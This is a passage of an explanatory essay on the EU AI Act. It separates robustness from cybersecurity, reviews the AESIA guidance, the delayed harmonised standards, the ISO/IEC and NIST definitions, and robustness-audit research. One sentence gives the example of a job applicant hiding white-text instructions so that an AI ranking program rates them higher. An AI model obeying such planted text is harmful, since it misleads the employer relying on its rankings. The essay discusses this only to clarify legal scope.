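| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Cybersecurity Act | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Machine learning research | Non-adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness |

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Such a certificate may cover accidental data loss as well as theft. But the AI Act treats accidents as a robustness issue, so a certified company would apparently have to show its protection against accidental loss again by other means.

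### Where a search for accidental failures belongs

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Its developers search for the combination of file format, font and column layout that pushes a strong candidate furthest down the list. Applicants choose their layouts for ordinary reasons, and none wants a low rank. But the search produces inputs designed to cause a mistake, which is what Article 15(5) describes.

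The developers' search still belongs under Article 15(4). Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties, and the developers are neither unauthorised nor third parties. They are testing whether the program could misread an honest applicant's file. If an applicant hides an instruction in white text to get a better rank, Article 15(5) applies, at least if "unauthorised" can describe someone the employer invited to send a file. Developers could use the same search program to look for both problems.

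It is less clear whether Article 15(4) *requires* such a search. The most defensible reading is that a provider may use a worst-case search to find accidental failures, and must then judge how likely and how serious they are. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would mean making the worst case as good as it can be, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. The Act also requires appropriate accuracy, and some methods that improve the worst case make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In addition, as *Lost in Vagueness* notes, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a provider can't ignore how often a failure will happen.

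The greater risk is that companies will treat every search for worst-case failures as a cybersecurity measure because researchers call such searches adversarial. Article 15(5) only requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider with no plausible attackers could reasonably do little about attacks. It would then drop the search for accidental failures along with the search for attacks.

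Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has avoided this in its non-binding guide to the robustness requirement. AESIA (2025) lists adversarial training and formal proofs among the methods for robustness, rather than leaving them to its separate guide on cybersecurity. In one of its examples, a classifier that recognises a car must still do so in every image made by rotating the original by five degrees. This is a worst-case requirement for a change that a crooked camera could cause. AESIA also recommends looking for points that are much less robust than their neighbours.

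AESIA's longer example is weaker. A police force uses a program to detect false crime reports. To check whether small differences in wording change the result, the provider replaces 5% of the words in each report at random, using a general list of Spanish words. If a replacement turns "knife" into "window", or removes a "not", the report no longer describes the same event, and a changed verdict may be correct. Random replacement would also tend to miss a rare wording that makes the program dismiss a true report, which AESIA considers the more serious error. A search through rewordings that people have checked for equal meaning would be a better test on both counts.

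### Dates and missing standards

Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An amending law set these dates, replacing the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The law firm Garrigues reported that the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would enter into force on 27 July. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

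One reason for the delay was the lack of *harmonised standards*. These are technical documents, and the law presumes that a system which conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. In practice, they will therefore largely determine what "as resilient as possible" means. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

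Work on standards for attacks is well ahead of work on standards for accidents. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Its scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5). Plans for a robustness standard have been less settled. In December 2025, AESIA expected a standard on accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of a series called EN 18229. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows a separate Part 5 on robustness that began only on 4 August 2026, 16 months before Article 15 first applies.

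Different working groups are writing the two standards. If the cybersecurity group describes worst-case searches and the robustness group describes averages, regulators will come to expect a division that is now a habit among researchers. The robustness group started recently enough that it could still include searches for accidental failures in its standard.

Outsiders may find it hard to follow that choice. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these organisations develop the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Copyright also restricts access to finished standards. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that researchers often work from other definitions because of this.

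### What ISO and NIST mean by robustness

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". (*Lost in Vagueness* calls this report a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research counts only the standard on quality management as harmonised.) The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same sentence in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, but with "under a variety of circumstances" instead.

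The ISO definition's "any" circumstances sets a worst-case standard over an unlimited set. No system can meet it, since every image classifier fails on a completely black picture. The NIST definition's "a variety" is so weak that two circumstances might satisfy it. The malaria program, which handled changes in brightness but not low contrast, would arguably meet the NIST definition and fail the ISO one. Neither definition specifies which changes count, how much loss of performance is tolerable, or whether good results in some conditions can make up for bad results in others.

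NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that keep harm to people low. This is useful because it addresses how bad errors are as well as how many there are. NIST separates causes much as the AI Act does, discussing robustness under validity and reliability and treating adversarial examples as a concern of security and resilience. Another ISO/IEC standard, 25059, groups the causes together, listing unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid data as threats alongside external interference and environmental conditions.

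The later parts of the ISO/IEC series divide the subject by method. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every change in a stated set. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods, which explore the possible inputs more widely. This division is close to the one between worst-case and probabilistic scores, and it doesn't depend on intent, because an engineer can use either method to test against an attack or a dirty lens.

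### Robustness as a claim with conditions

In their October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues have an auditor judge a specific *robustness claim* rather than try to settle on one general definition. The claim states that a particular system will maintain a stated behaviour under stated conditions, and it includes a criterion for passing. For example, a claim might be that an image classifier keeps a minimum accuracy when its test images contain Gaussian noise of a given strength. Evidence for that claim doesn't count as evidence about the classifier's accuracy on images with fog.

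One study derived 43 requirements for audits from 74 publications and had 128 practitioners rate them in July and August 2026. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the threshold for strong support. The requirements include using the same vocabulary throughout an audit, because engineers, lawyers and managers often mean different things by "robustness" or "failure". They also include stating whether the audit covers adversarial robustness, non-adversarial robustness or both, and naming the specific conditions.

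The survey shows that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but not that audits following them catch more failures, which the researchers acknowledge nobody has tested. High agreement is also easy to get for advice such as checking data for errors.

The format still allows the old confusion, because an auditor has to state the cause explicitly but indicates the way of scoring only through the choice of metric and pass mark. Owotogbe and colleagues list very different kinds of suitable metrics, including performance under test conditions, a guaranteed bound and a probability. A careful auditor would therefore make the way of scoring clear, but a hurried one could write "non-adversarial robustness, accuracy at least 84%" without saying whether the figure is an average over conditions or the lowest among them.

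### Naming the cause and the score separately

The obvious remedy is to state separately whether the changes are intended and how they are scored, for instance "unintended changes, scored by the worst case". Robustness can be defined by target, modifier, domain and tolerance without mentioning who makes the change, which shows that the two can be separated.

An attacker picks the most damaging change available, so the presence of an attacker is a reason to look at a model's worst-case score. But accidents can also bring a model close to its worst case, so the absence of an attacker isn't a reason to look only at the average.

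Another objection is that investigators often can't establish intent. A sticker on a road sign may be a prank, an advertisement or an attempt to mislead cars. Separate names help here, because a developer can measure the worst case over stickers of a given size without knowing why someone put them there, even though the legal duty may depend on the reason.

A more serious problem is that the two labels don't show which changes were tested. If a laboratory tested the malaria program only for changes in brightness, it could accurately report "unintended changes, worst case" and still miss the failure at low contrast. The list of changes matters at least as much as the labels, so a report can't leave out the conditions that Owotogbe and colleagues require.

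Established usage is also hard to change. "Adversarial training" appears in thousands of papers, and "adversarial examples" is now in a statute. Few researchers will rename either, and they don't need to. Each paper or audit report can include a sentence stating who or what is supposed to cause the changes and how the errors enter the score. The case for including this information is stronger for standards, because companies will copy their wording into contracts and test plans. The group that began work on the European robustness standard in August 2026 could require both statements, next to the list of changes tested, without deciding what "adversarial" means.
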